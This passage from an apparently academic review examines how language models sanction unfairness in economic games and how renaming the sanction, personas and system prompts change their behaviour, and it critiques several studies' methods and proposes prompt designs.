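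GPT-4o's results are the most striking, with sanctions in 13 second-party trials and 98 third-party trials, but they are unusual. The other four models without extended reasoning sanctioned in at least 90 trials of each game. Rates that high leave little room for a difference between the games to show, even if the models apply different standards in them. Reasoning lowered second-party sanctioning in all five pairs of models. It lowered third-party sanctioning in three pairs and raised it slightly in the other two, so it did not always make models less punitive. No model sanctioned more often as a victim than as an outsider, although people usually do.

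Could one standard of fairness produce these numbers? In a widely used model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people dislike unequal payoffs. A player's satisfaction is their own payoff minus a weight *e* for each point by which another player is ahead of them and a weight *g* for each point by which another player is behind. With several other players, these penalties are averaged. The weight *g* is below 1, since otherwise people would throw away their own money just to stop being ahead.

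In the second-party game, the model has 50 points and its partner has 200. The sanction leaves them with 44 and 170, so the model gives up 6 points to narrow the gap by 24, from 150 to 126. This is worthwhile if 24*e* is greater than 6, which means *e* must be above 0.25.

In the third-party game, the model has 100 points, the taker has 130 and the victim has 50. The sanction leaves the model with 94 and the taker with 100, so the model is 6 points behind the taker instead of 30, and 44 points ahead of the victim instead of 50. Averaged over the two other players, this improvement is worth 12*e* + 3*g*, and the sanction is worthwhile if that is greater than the 6 points the model gives up. Because *g* is below 1, this again requires *e* to be above 0.25.

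So any player of this kind who punishes as an outsider should also punish as a victim. GPT-4o did the opposite in most trials, and o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking tend to do the same.

The ultimatum game is another check. A responder with weight *e* rejects an offer *m* when *m* is less than *e* × (100 − 2*m*). If *e* is 0.25, the lowest acceptable offer is about 17, so a model that sanctions in the other games should reject anything lower. On average, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 would accept 10, and both Gemini models and o1 would accept less. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and the two versions of Qwen3 come close to passing both checks.

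For most of the models, this rules out an aversion to unequal payoffs with fixed weights, but it doesn't rule out other standards of fairness. Many people think that taking, the third-party offence, is worse than failing to give. A model that applied this standard would respond to how an inequality arose as well as how large it was. That could explain GPT-4o's gap between 13 and 98 without word association. If GPT-4o were responding to the vocabulary of punishment, the "Penalty phase" label in the second-party prompt should have produced the opposite gap. Li and Shirado also told the models that future interaction was uncertain, which gives a victim a practical reason to punish and makes GPT-4o's restraint harder to explain.

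We can also look for a common standard in how generous the models are themselves. Qwen3-30B with extended thinking gave away an average of 9.9 points out of 100 in the dictator game but demanded at least 21.2 as a responder, so on average it would have rejected its own offer. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in 100 trials of the prisoner's dilemma or 100 of the public goods game, yet it sanctioned the taker in all 100 third-party trials. R1 may still have a standard, since people can be hypocrites too, but a high sanctioning rate is a poor guide to how the same model will treat others.

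### Fitting preferences to choices

Economists often infer what someone wants from what they choose. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, applied this method to ten models with downloadable weights. Its main game was a dictator game without punishment, but it tests the same idea of a preference that doesn't change with the wording.

Cook and colleagues varied the size of the pot, whether the model had to give a reason, and the perspective. Most models offered close to half. Gemma 3, from Google, offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, usually offered very little. The size of the pot did not meaningfully change any model's offers. They then fitted Fehr and Schmidt's weights, using a statistical model with random noise that is closely related to the logit regression above, and found stronger inequality aversion in nearly all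 the language models than in people. The weight for aversion to being ahead is about 0.4 in their human benchmark and was between 1.5 and 3.7 for most of the language models.

The direction of that comparison is more reliable than its size. In a dictator game, any weight above 0.5 makes an equal split the best choice. The difference between a weight of 1.5 and one of 3.7 depends only on how often the model chose something other than an equal split, so it reflects the model's repetitiveness as much as its aversion to inequality.

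These preferences depended on the wording of the prompt, although Cook and colleagues call them consistent, mainly because they did not depend on the size of the pot. When Mistral Small 3.1 played as "you", it offered about 16% of the pot. When the prompt described "Player A" and "Player B" and asked the model to play as Player A, it offered about 44%. The payoffs were the same, although in the first-person version the recipient was also the person writing the prompt. When the model only had to advise Player A, the offer fell to about 1%, a drop that is easier to defend because an adviser has a client to serve.

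Cook and colleagues also disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader decides how large a discount to offer a buyer. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price, so the trader always does best by offering no discount, just as the dictator does best by giving nothing. Both Llama 4 models they tested dropped their offers to zero, and other models lowered theirs. A person might well behave the same way, since few people think that a trader owes a buyer half of the position. The result counts against a fairness ideal based only on payoffs but is compatible with one that distinguishes gifts from trades.

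The models' written reasons suggest memorisation, though. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, defended an offer of 40% by citing research on which offers people commonly accept. That research concerns the ultimatum game, in which a rejected proposer gets nothing. In this game a rejected dictator keeps the whole pot, so it didn't matter whether the other player would accept. Gemma 3 made the same mistake but reached the opposite answer, explaining that the other player would accept a tiny amount rather than nothing. Both models had apparently recognised a famous game and answered a question about it that they had not been asked. Cook and colleagues think the trading version worked partly because it steered models away from what they had read about such games.

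One of their results better supports the idea of a general standard. They wrote pairs of trading prompts that differed only in whether the model was "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable", and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. They then added this difference back at various strengths while the model played the ordinary dictator game. Offers moved towards zero or towards half, depending on the direction. An internal distinction between fairness and self-interest found in the trading setting therefore also affects offers in the dictator game, even though the model behaves differently in the two settings by default. It is unknown whether adding the difference would also change how often a model sanctions.

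The preferences looked much less stable in a harder task. Cook and colleagues had the models look for work. The models received a daily unemployment benefit and a wage offer, which they could accept for life or turn down. A consistent worker has a threshold, rejecting every wage below it and accepting every wage above it. The larger models usually had one, but the smallest accepted almost anything. The researchers used each threshold to calculate a discount factor, which measures how much the model valued tomorrow's income relative to today's. For Mistral Small 3.1, it was about 0.64 when the task was described as a job search and 0.18 when described as selling a financial asset.

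The threshold test is easy to apply to punishment. If an experimenter holds the split fixed and raises the cost of punishing, an agent with stable preferences should switch from punishing to accepting no more than once, apart from occasional slips. If it applies the same standard under every wording, it should also switch at the same cost each time. GPT-3.5 fails the first part of this test with 15:15 splits, because as the cost rose, its punishment rate in Liu and colleagues' data went from 42% up to 83% and then fell back.

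## Changing the name of the sanction

The simplest way to check whether an agent applies the same standard under different wordings is to rename the sanction and change nothing else. Teo did this with agents built on the Qwen 2.5 models.

### One sanction, four names

In Teo's public goods game, the prompt called the units of the sanction "punishment points", "deduction points", "fees" or just "points", and the verb changed to match. Under every name, each unit cost the sender 1 token and removed 3 from the target.

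The table gives the average contribution in the final round, out of 20 tokens. A 14B model has 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The "No sanction" column comes from games without the sanctioning stage.

| Model size | No sanction | "Punishment" | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 11.08 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 12.57 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 |
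| 14B | 12.47 | 10.70 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.98 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 |

Adding a punishment stage to this game raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but it nearly always lowered these agents' final contributions. Teo concludes that the sanction's cost causes the drop, rather than the connotations of its name, because no ordering of the names from mild to harsh holds at every size.

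Part of this conclusion holds. If a harsh word discouraged cooperation, contributions should be lowest when the sanction is called "punishment". This is true only of the 7B model. At the other three sizes, contributions are higher under "punishment" than under any of the other three names.

The name may still matter, because the cost is the same under all four names and so cannot explain the differences between them. At 14B, contributions are 4.78 tokens higher under "punishment" than under "points", while adding the sanction under its default name, "deduction", lowers them by only 2.18. The gap between names is also larger than the effect of the default sanction at 7B (3.46 against 1.97) and at 32B (2.49 against 0.51). At 7B, agents who could charge "fees" contributed slightly more than agents who had no sanction. The experiment also did not vary the cost, so it cannot show that the cost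 is what lowers contributions.

Teo gives no intervals for these averages, so some of the spread may be due to chance. Even if all the differences were random, the widest gap among four averages would tend to be about 1.8 times as large as the gap between two. Teo's main experiment used 24 groups for each combination of settings. If the comparison of names did too, and final contributions varied between groups with a standard deviation of 5 tokens, the 4.78-token gap would be about 3.3 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance even for the widest of six pairwise gaps. If most groups instead contributed either nearly everything or nearly nothing, the standard deviation could approach 10, and the gap would be only about 1.7 standard errors. The smaller standard deviation seems more likely because copies of one model tend to behave alike, but confirming this would require the group-level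 data.

The table also shows a pattern that ordering the names by harshness misses. At 1.5B, 14B and 32B, "punishment" comes first and "deduction" second, with "fee" and "points" well behind. Only the first two names make it obvious that the target loses something. The effect may therefore depend on how clearly a name describes the sanction rather than on how harsh it sounds. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and the 7B model doesn't fit it, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

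### What contributions reveal about sanctions

Final contributions measure sanctioning only indirectly, and Teo's prompts may have weakened the link further. The paper's appendix is meant to reproduce every prompt the agents received, and its contribution prompts never mention the sanction. They list earlier contributions and the agent's own earnings. If agents in the sanctioning games saw these prompts, they chose their contributions without being told that anyone could sanction them. That alone could explain why the sanction failed to encourage cooperation, since human players know about the sanctioning stage in advance. In that case, the name could affect contributions only through the sanctions that agents actually imposed, which would show up as lower earnings. First-round contributions, which come before any sanction, should then differ between the four names only by chance, so those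 differences would show how much variation chance produces.

It would be better to measure sanctioning directly, as Bin Tareaf did in a public goods game with the same 1:3 sanction. In the median model, agents punished in 97% of runs and typically spent 2.5 points per agent per round. But Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions did not change when the option was available. Renaming the sanction cannot make such a model sanction less, so testing new names on it can only show whether any of them makes it start sanctioning.

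Across Bin Tareaf's models, heavier spending on punishment went with larger falls in contributions. That relationship need not hold between versions of a prompt given to one model, so it supports only a weak inference about Teo's agents. If it does hold, the low contributions under "points" and "fee" suggest that the agents sanctioned more under these milder names, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the word "punish" prompted agents to punish.

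### Whom the agents sanctioned

Teo also measured whom the agents punished, by regressing the punishment each player received on that player's contribution. A positive slope means that players who contributed more received more punishment.

| Model size | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5B | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3B | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7B | 0.54 | −0.54 |
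| 14B | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32B | −0.25 | −0.30 |

People sometimes punish generous players too, and one explanation is that free riders are taking revenge on generous players who punished them earlier. Teo found no sign of this among the agents. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it sent in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. Teo argues that the agents target the most conspicuous contributor from the start, before there is anything to avenge. This explanation fits the 1.5B and 14B models, but the 7B model punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the whole game.

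The prompt may be part of the reason. As printed, the sanctioning prompt lists what each member put in the pot but does not repeat the rules. An agent that read only this prompt would not learn that contributions benefit everyone, so it would have little basis for deciding who deserves a sanction.

Teo reports that the slope changed substantially with the name of the sanction, but gives a slope only for each model size, not for each name. Slopes for each name would be more informative than the contributions. If agents took "points" to be a reward, they would give more points to generous players, and the slope would be higher under "points" than under "deduction". If "punishment" made agents harsher towards free riders, the slope would be lower under "punishment". If the word encouraged sanctioning in general, agents would assign more units to everyone and the slope would stay about the same.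 Any comparison of amounts would also have to account for the answers that Teo's program could not read, which it recorded as zeros.

### Renaming actions in other games

Few experiments have renamed a sanction for language models, but several from 2026 rename other actions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, changed the wording of a 50-round prisoner's dilemma in steps. They first removed a sentence identifying mutual defection as the game's equilibrium, the outcome from which neither player gains by deviating alone. They then removed the game's name, doubled every payoff and added 1 (which leaves the best choices unchanged), and finally replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often the first player cooperated when two copies of a model played each other.

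| Wording | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium sentence removed | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game's name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated until the word "Cooperate" disappeared. Qwen2.5-32B's public goods contributions varied by only 2.49 tokens between names in Teo's experiment, yet the name of an action can greatly affect its behaviour. The two manipulations differ in strength, though, because all of Teo's names indicate something about what the action does and "Circle" does not. The figures in the last row also varied a lot between runs. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the randomness from the models' answers, Qwen2.5-32B cooperated in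 8% of rounds and Qwen2.5-72B in all of them.

Llama-3-8B, by contrast, nearly always defected in the named game but cooperated about half the time when the name was removed and the action labels stayed the same. An experimenter who replaced everything at once would have seen its cooperation rise from 2% to 72% and might have attributed the increase to the new labels.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined which action Llama-3-8B favoured at each of its 32 layers. When the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the model swung sharply towards cooperation in the late layers, before the final layer partly reversed this. The late swing disappeared when the actions were called "Circle" and "Square". This is unusually direct evidence that the model responds to particular words, but it explains only part of the model's behaviour. Removing the game's name raised cooperation from 2% to 100%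 when answers were generated without randomness, yet hardly changed the internal pattern.

Even with neutral labels, a model's choices may not reflect its preferences. In the internal tests with "Circle" and "Square", the model favoured whichever action the players had repeated in the history it was shown. A neutrally labelled repeated game could therefore measure imitation instead of preference. A one-off third-party game avoids this problem because it has no history to imitate.

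Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found far less sensitivity to wording. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and add 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, everyone loses their savings with a stated probability. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and the loss a "disaster", and said that the group "must" reach the target. Replacing these phrases with plain ones did not change the five models' pattern of contributions. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

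This may not show a stable preference, because four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. New wording had little effect on their behaviour largely because almost nothing else changed it either. Bin Tareaf found a more extreme case in the ultimatum game, where Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers, even offers of 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. A test of name changes should therefore also vary the payoffs, to check that the agent responds to them at all.

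### Choosing names that match

Teo's four names differ in more than harshness. Charging a fee usually means collecting money in return for something. The prompt specifies that each fee removes 3 tokens from the target, but not who gets them. An agent that expects to collect the tokens would think it gains 2 tokens per fee instead of losing 1.

"Points" can sound like a reward, so an agent might misread the prompt and give points to the most generous player, when each point would take 3 tokens from that player. This mistake would discourage generosity, which is consistent with the very low contributions under "points" at 14B, although Teo's figures cannot confirm that it happened. "Deduct" and "punish" both make it clear that the target loses something, and "punish" also implies that the target deserves it.

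For a fair comparison, every version should state the full consequences in the same words, including what happens to the tokens that the target loses. The names should also fit the same sentence. "Punish Player 1" and "debit Player 1" do, but "assign points to Player 1" has a different structure. None of the names should suggest a benefit to the target or a payment to the agent. The names should then differ only in how much blame they imply, which people can rate in advance, much as Capraro and Vanzo had people rate the actions in their dictator games.

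The experimenter can check whether an agent understands each name by asking what every player would earn under each choice. Huynh and colleagues asked their models about payoffs in separate calls, so that the answers could not influence play. Similar questions about a sanction would show whether agents make more mistakes under "fee" or "points" than under "deduct". Correct answers do not guarantee that an agent will use the payoffs when it plays. Several of Huynh and colleagues' models could identify the higher-earning strategy at a given risk but still contributed the same amount at every risk.

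Experiments need more than one pair of words to represent "harsh" and "mild" language. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a public goods game rules of behaviour, each written in several ways that were meant to be equivalent. Different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality could move the outcome in opposite directions, and moving a sentence within the agent's profile could also change its effect. They point out that running one sentence many times does not separate the effect of the idea from the effect of its wording. They did not vary the name of a sanction, but the same reasoning applies. An experimenter studying blame should test "penalise" as well as "punish", and "deduct from" as well as "debit".

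The old name can also remain in places that are easy to miss. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the prompt for the sanctioning stage has agents enter their decisions in fields called "punishments" and "rewards". If someone rewrote the instructions but kept those fields, the word "punishments" would still be in the prompt, next to where the agent answers.

### One prompt, rewritten part by part

The following prompt for a third-party game has three parts that can change separately: the title of the stage, the verb and the noun.

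> Player 1 divided 30 points with Player 2, keeping 20 and giving 10. Player 2 had no say in the division. You are Player 3 and have 20 points. In this debit stage, you may debit Player 1 by assigning 3 debit units to Player 1. Each unit takes 1 point from you and 3 from Player 1. Nobody receives the points that Player 1 loses. If you assign the units, Player 1 ends with 11 points, Player 2 with 10 and you with 17. If you assign none, Player 1 ends with 20, Player 2 with 10 and you with 20. Reply with "3" to assign the units or "0" to assign none.

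Player 3 has 20 points so that a dislike of having fewer points than Player 1 gives it no reason to sanction. The prompt also gives everyone's final earnings, so an agent doesn't have to infer them from the word "debit".

| Version | Stage title | Verb | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Debit stage | debit | debit units |
| Title changed | Punishment stage | debit | debit units |
| Verb changed | Debit stage | punish | debit units |
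| Noun changed | Debit stage | debit | punishment units |
| All changed | Punishment stage | punish | punishment units |

Teo's design compares only conditions similar to the first and last rows, because the verb and noun always changed together. The middle rows show which part of the prompt causes a difference. The title needs its own row because it can imply a judgement by itself, as "Penalty phase" does in Li and Shirado's second-party prompt.

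Suppose the agent sanctions 40% of the time in the baseline version, 45% with the new title, 60% with the new verb and 42% with the new noun. These changes raise the log-odds of sanctioning by about 0.20, 0.81 and 0.08. If the effects add up on this scale, the version with all three changes should have a sanctioning rate of about 67%. A rate of 80% would suggest that the words reinforce one another, perhaps because punishment mentioned three times looks like a theme rather than a turn of phrase. To find out which words reinforce one another, the experimenter would need to test the three remaining versions, each of which changes two of the three parts.

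A label-free version replaces the second stage with two outcomes:

> **Second stage.** Choose one option.
>
> Option A: Player 1 ends with 11 points, Player 2 with 10 and you with 17.
>
> Option B: Player 1 ends with 20 points, Player 2 with 10 and you with 20.

Showing only the outcomes removes the name of the sanction, but also the idea of doing something to Player 1. An agent that objects to harming people might choose Option A in this version but refuse to "debit" anyone. To separate the effect of the name from the effect of the act, another version can keep the letters and describe the act plainly, as in "Pay 3 points to remove 9 points from Player 1". If the agent sanctions less under this description than under the bare outcomes, it is probably responding to the act of taking points away, since neither version gives that act a special name.

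The letters can also introduce a bias. In the repeated games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a model assigned too much probability to the letter A, even when A was no longer listed first. The order of the options can have a separate effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf lowered Llama-3.1's cooperation by 40 percentage points by changing only the order of the two actions. The sanction should therefore be A in half the prompts and B in the other half, and each letter should be listed first equally often. The label-free version then needs four arrangements, and the versions with words need two, one with "3" listed first and one with "0" listed first.

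Each version should then appear with several splits. At 20:10, an agent might sanction almost every time whatever the prompt says, so a milder split such as 17:13 gives the wording more room to change the rate. An equal split of 15:15 has no unfairness to correct, and the sanction leaves Player 1 with 6 points, Player 2 with 15 and Player 3 with 17. If "punish" raises the sanctioning rate here too, its effect goes beyond making the agent stricter about unfair divisions.

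Teo's targeting results are a reason to add a generous allocator, who keeps 10 points and gives away 20. Agents that sanction this allocator in every version of the prompt are probably following a memorised rule against unequal splits. If they sanction the allocator only when the prompt says "punish", the word is causing the sanction.

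## Changing the agent's role and persona

An agent can play the third-party game knowing only that it is Player 3, but most prompts add details, such as the role of judge, an age and personality scores, or an instruction to act for someone else. Each of these can change how often the agent punishes, but for different reasons, and experiments often change several of them together.

### Position, identity and whose choice it is

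An agent's position is its place in the game and what that place entitles it to do. Liu and colleagues' rules gave each agent "the authority" to decide on Player 1's proposal, and Zhou and colleagues called the same position "the judge". Neither phrase changes the payoffs, but a judge may have a duty to act where a bystander does not. Some human participants in Eriksson and colleagues' study drew this distinction too, refusing to reduce a payoff because they didn't think it was their role to punish.

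Details of an agent's identity, such as age or home town, give it almost no guidance on how to respond to a 20:10 split, while a motive, such as hating to see others cheated, gives it a great deal. Many personas include both, so either could cause a change in behaviour.

The prompt also determines whether the agent chooses for itself, chooses on behalf of a client, or predicts what someone else would choose. Unlike a choice, a prediction can be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' game, people punished in 35% of decisions, so a model that predicted them well would answer "punish" about 35% of the time, regardless of what it would choose for itself.

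Personas make this last distinction less clear. Liu and colleagues ended each persona description by telling the agent to forget that it was an AI model and to be the human participant. A model could reasonably treat this as a request to predict what, for example, a 26-year-old man from Wuxi would do.

### What personas did to punishment

Liu and colleagues repeated their main experiment without the personas, which gives the most direct evidence on how a persona affects punishment. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the agents' individual punishment rates.

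| | Mean with persona | Mean without | Spread with persona | Spread without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| o3-mini | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The human mean was 0.35, with a spread of 0.21. Personas closed less than a fifth of the gap between o3-mini and that mean, and about a twelfth of the gap for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 changed by one percentage point, which was statistically significant only because there were a thousand pairs of agents. GPT-3.5 did not change significantly. It also received a separate message, added to stop it refusing to play, that cast it as a fictional human participant, so even its "no persona" condition may have included a kind of persona.

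Personas changed the spread of punishment rates across agents far more than the mean. Without personas, only chance separates agents built on the same model. If each of the 60 decisions were an independent coin toss, the agents' punishment rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.065. With personas, the standard deviation was 0.18 for o3-mini and 0.11 for DeepSeek-R1, too large for chance to explain. An o3-mini agent one standard deviation below the average punished in half of its decisions, and one the same distance above punished in 86%. The average is a poor measure of how much a persona matters, because strict and lenient personas largely cancelled each other out.

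Without personas, both DeepSeek models, R1 and V3, punished in 83% of decisions, with hardly any spread. A memorised rule against unequal splits would produce this figure, though other mixtures of choices could too. Adding personas moved many R1 agents away from that rate, while V3 agents stayed close to it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that personas made the models more like people. As part of their evidence, they measured how closely agents' choices in each of the 60 decisions matched their choices in every other decision, then compared the resulting pattern with the human one. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.65 with personas and 0.03 without them for o3-mini, and 0.41 with personas and 0.06 without them for R1.

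The low figures are unsurprising, because copies of one agent have no lasting differences that could form a pattern. The high figures show that the personas created differences with a partly human structure, but not that any agent resembled the person whose scores it was given, because the method never compares the two directly. Agents that differed only in how strict or lenient they were might also do fairly well on this measure.

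Personas may also have changed how agents weighed the cost of punishing. Liu and colleagues estimated how much each piece of information contributed to their classifier's predictions. For o3-mini, the share due to cost was 44% without personas and 27% with them, while the share due to how pleasant or unpleasant the agent said it felt rose from 27% to 43%. But the share due to cost could fall even if every agent responded to cost as before. If personas made reported feelings vary more between agents, those reports would become more useful for prediction and account for a larger share. Fitting the regression separately with and without personas would show whether personas changed how agents traded off unfairness against cost.

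The persona text included a sentence telling the agent to forget that it was an AI model, so removing the persona presumably removed that sentence too. Some of the effect could therefore come from the instruction to act like a human rather than from the description of one.

### A score that nearly gives the answer

In one persona, Liu and colleagues tell the agent that its justice sensitivity as an observer is 12, that the average is about 32, and that higher scores mean greater sensitivity to injustice. The agent then has to decide, as an observer, whether to pay to punish an injustice. It would presumably take the score of 12 as a hint to let most offenders off, and a score of 50 as a hint to punish most of them.

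The same score affects a human volunteer's decision differently. A questionnaire measures a person's disposition with some error, and the person decides without the score in front of them, under many influences that the questionnaire missed. An agent has the score in its prompt, and the score and the other lines of its persona are all that distinguish it from other copies of the model.

Traits should therefore make more difference in models than in people, and they did. Liu and colleagues examined seven characteristics: age, gender, justice sensitivity, emotional reactivity, depressive tendency, autistic traits and social value orientation (how much weight someone gives to other people's payoffs). For all seven, the difference in punishment between high and low scorers, or between groups, was smallest among people. They suggest this is because human behaviour is more complex and varied. That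 is surely part of the reason, but the agents had also read their own scores, along with an explanation of what a high score meant.

A correlation between stated justice sensitivity and punishment therefore shows that a model can interpret the phrase "justice sensitivity", but it is weak evidence that the model has reproduced whatever makes some people punish more than others. An experimenter could get better evidence by deleting only the justice-sensitivity line from the persona and checking whether each agent's punishment rate still tracked that of its human counterpart. The experimenter could also shuffle the scores between agents. Agents that simply follow the number would then punish more like the people whose scores they received than like their own counterparts.

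Other personas state the behaviour even more openly. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 20 characters for a repeated game much like the prisoner's dilemma. One character, Hugo, retaliates if betrayed, while Miguel refuses to exploit anyone even at personal cost. An agent that punishes a betrayal as Hugo is following its instructions. The study compared the characters with one another but not with an agent that had no character, so it can't show how far any character moved a model from its usual play.

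### Characters and system prompts in the dictator game

The remaining experiments on roles and personas measured generosity or cooperation, not punishment. They show how strongly a description can steer a model, but its effect on punishment may differ.

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They wrote three descriptions for each type of character, such as "ruthless equities trader" for a competitive agent and "selfless philanthropist" for an altruistic one. They described the control agents as a participant in a psychology experiment, as a helpful assistant, or not at all.

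| Character | Dictator game: average share given | Repeated prisoner's dilemma: cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The descriptions did not mention the payoffs of either game, but phrases like "prioritizes personal gain" already suggest how to play. Every dictator, including the philanthropist, also read that the object was to earn money for itself. The altruistic characters still gave away 44% on average, so the character seems to have influenced their choices more than the stated goal did.

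Even so, giving an agent a motive doesn't determine all its choices. In the repeated game, altruistic characters in the two older versions of GPT-3.5 cooperated less with partners who defected, but those in the newest version cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever the partner did. The wording was the same, so the difference came from how each version interpreted altruism. Likewise, a sanctioning rate measured with a persona applies only to that persona in that version of the model.

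A system prompt can also shift generosity without describing a character for the game. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, eight models divided $10 under eight system prompts. One prompt was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were long prompts from the chat products DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The short prompts made little difference to most models. DeepSeek's prompt made several models markedly more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. Grok's prompt also made several models markedly more generous, while Claude's had no significant effect. The paper is inconsistent about Llama, which it lists both among the models that became more generous and among those that did not change significantly.

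These results are harder to explain as obedience than the philanthropist's generosity was, because the companies wrote their prompts to run chat services, not to tell a player how to divide $10. Perhaps the long prompts encouraged an accommodating manner that carried over to the game. Whatever the reason, an experimenter cannot assume that a model tested with an empty system prompt will punish at the same rate inside a commercial product.

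### When a role outweighs the payoffs

The largest reported effect of a persona comes from an environmental policy game. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, each with two possible actions. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, it was an equilibrium for the industrialist to pollute, the government not to regulate, the activist not to campaign and the citizen to buy cheap goods. In one of these, the industrialist earned at least 9.5 from polluting and at most 3 from producing cleanly, whatever the others did.

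With personas and a full table of payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B's agents never reached this equilibrium in 60 runs. Without personas, they reached it in 54 of 60, a change of 90 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the change was 65 points. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never reached it with or without personas, so the headline figure of 90 points applies to only one of the four models.

Removing the personas also changed the agents' instructions. Agents without a persona were told that they were players in a strategic game and should choose an action based on the payoff information. Manoranjan and Gaikwad say these agents were also instructed to reason towards an equilibrium. Agents with a persona were instead told about their motives. The industrialist, for example, preferred profit but worried that scandals might bring harsh regulation. The 90-point difference therefore combines the effects of removing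 an identity and adding a goal.

The measure also magnifies changes in individual behaviour, because all four agents have to pick the equilibrium action in the same run. Suppose the agent told that it is an activist always campaigns, as one might expect, and the other three always follow the payoffs. Three-quarters of the choices would match the equilibrium, but the group would reach it in 0% of runs.

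The agents without personas were also probably not just following the payoffs. In the other 41 scenarios, the environmentally friendly outcome was an equilibrium and the harmful one was not, so agents who understood the payoffs should have done well there too. Yet when the payoffs were shown, removing the personas lowered Qwen2.5-32B's equilibrium rate from 75% to 17%. The personas may have helped by pointing towards the right actions, and without them the model may have tended to choose whatever sounded most self-interested. The actions kept names such as "POLLUTE" and "CLEAN" in every condition, which would have made that easy.

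Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven versions of the persona text. One gave only the name of the role. Another told agents to use the persona only for style and to maximise their numerical payoff. Comparing these two with the full personas could separate the effects of the role, its motives and the goal of the game. But the main result is a count of the different outcomes the seven versions produced, which averaged between 2.2 and 2.4 per scenario, so it doesn't show how each version changed what agents did.

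### Choosing, advising and predicting

Acting for a client can change a model's choices a great deal, as it did when Mistral Small 3.1 advised a dictator in Cook and colleagues' experiment. To study what people expect of a model acting for someone else, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to rate decisions in the dictator and ultimatum games. Participants rated the dictator's offers as somewhat less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did, but they rated rejecting an offer as no less appropriate for a model than for a person. No model made choices in this study, and rejecting an offer differs from fining a stranger. Still, the ratings suggest that people don't object to a machine enforcing fairness for someone else, so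 an agent that sanctioned equally often for itself and for a client would not clearly be going against what people expect.

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a standard test of social value orientation, using two system prompts. The test has six questions, each with nine ways to divide points between oneself and another person. With one prompt, the model played a participant who should pick the option it most preferred. With the other, it played an expert predicting what a participant would most prefer.

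Most models gave similar answers as participants and as forecasters, with predictions slightly more generous on average. The exception was GPT-5.4, which was self-interested as a participant and prosocial as a forecaster when the options were in their usual order. These answers can be consistent, because the two most common scores in the human sample were both well inside the prosocial range, and a good forecaster should predict prosocial choices even if it would choose differently. Reversing the order of the options made the models less generous on average but made GPT-5.4 more generous, so a study using a single order could misjudge the effect of the role.

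Saponara and colleagues then had the models play a centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot or taking most of it and ending the game. A model's own score on the test did not predict how it played, though eight models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. But when the prompt listed a real participant's answers and summarised them with a label, more generous profiles generally led to less taking. Using a range of these profiles also brought the models' play closer to the human data, reducing the average error by 25% in one version of the game and 36% in the other.

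The prompt that cast the model as a participant told it that it "must act accordingly", so this is another case of an agent following a description of itself. A model can choose moves that fit a stated preference even if its own answers on one task reveal little about what it will do on another. Saponara and colleagues conclude that such profiles are useful for simulating people whether or not the model has stable preferences of its own.

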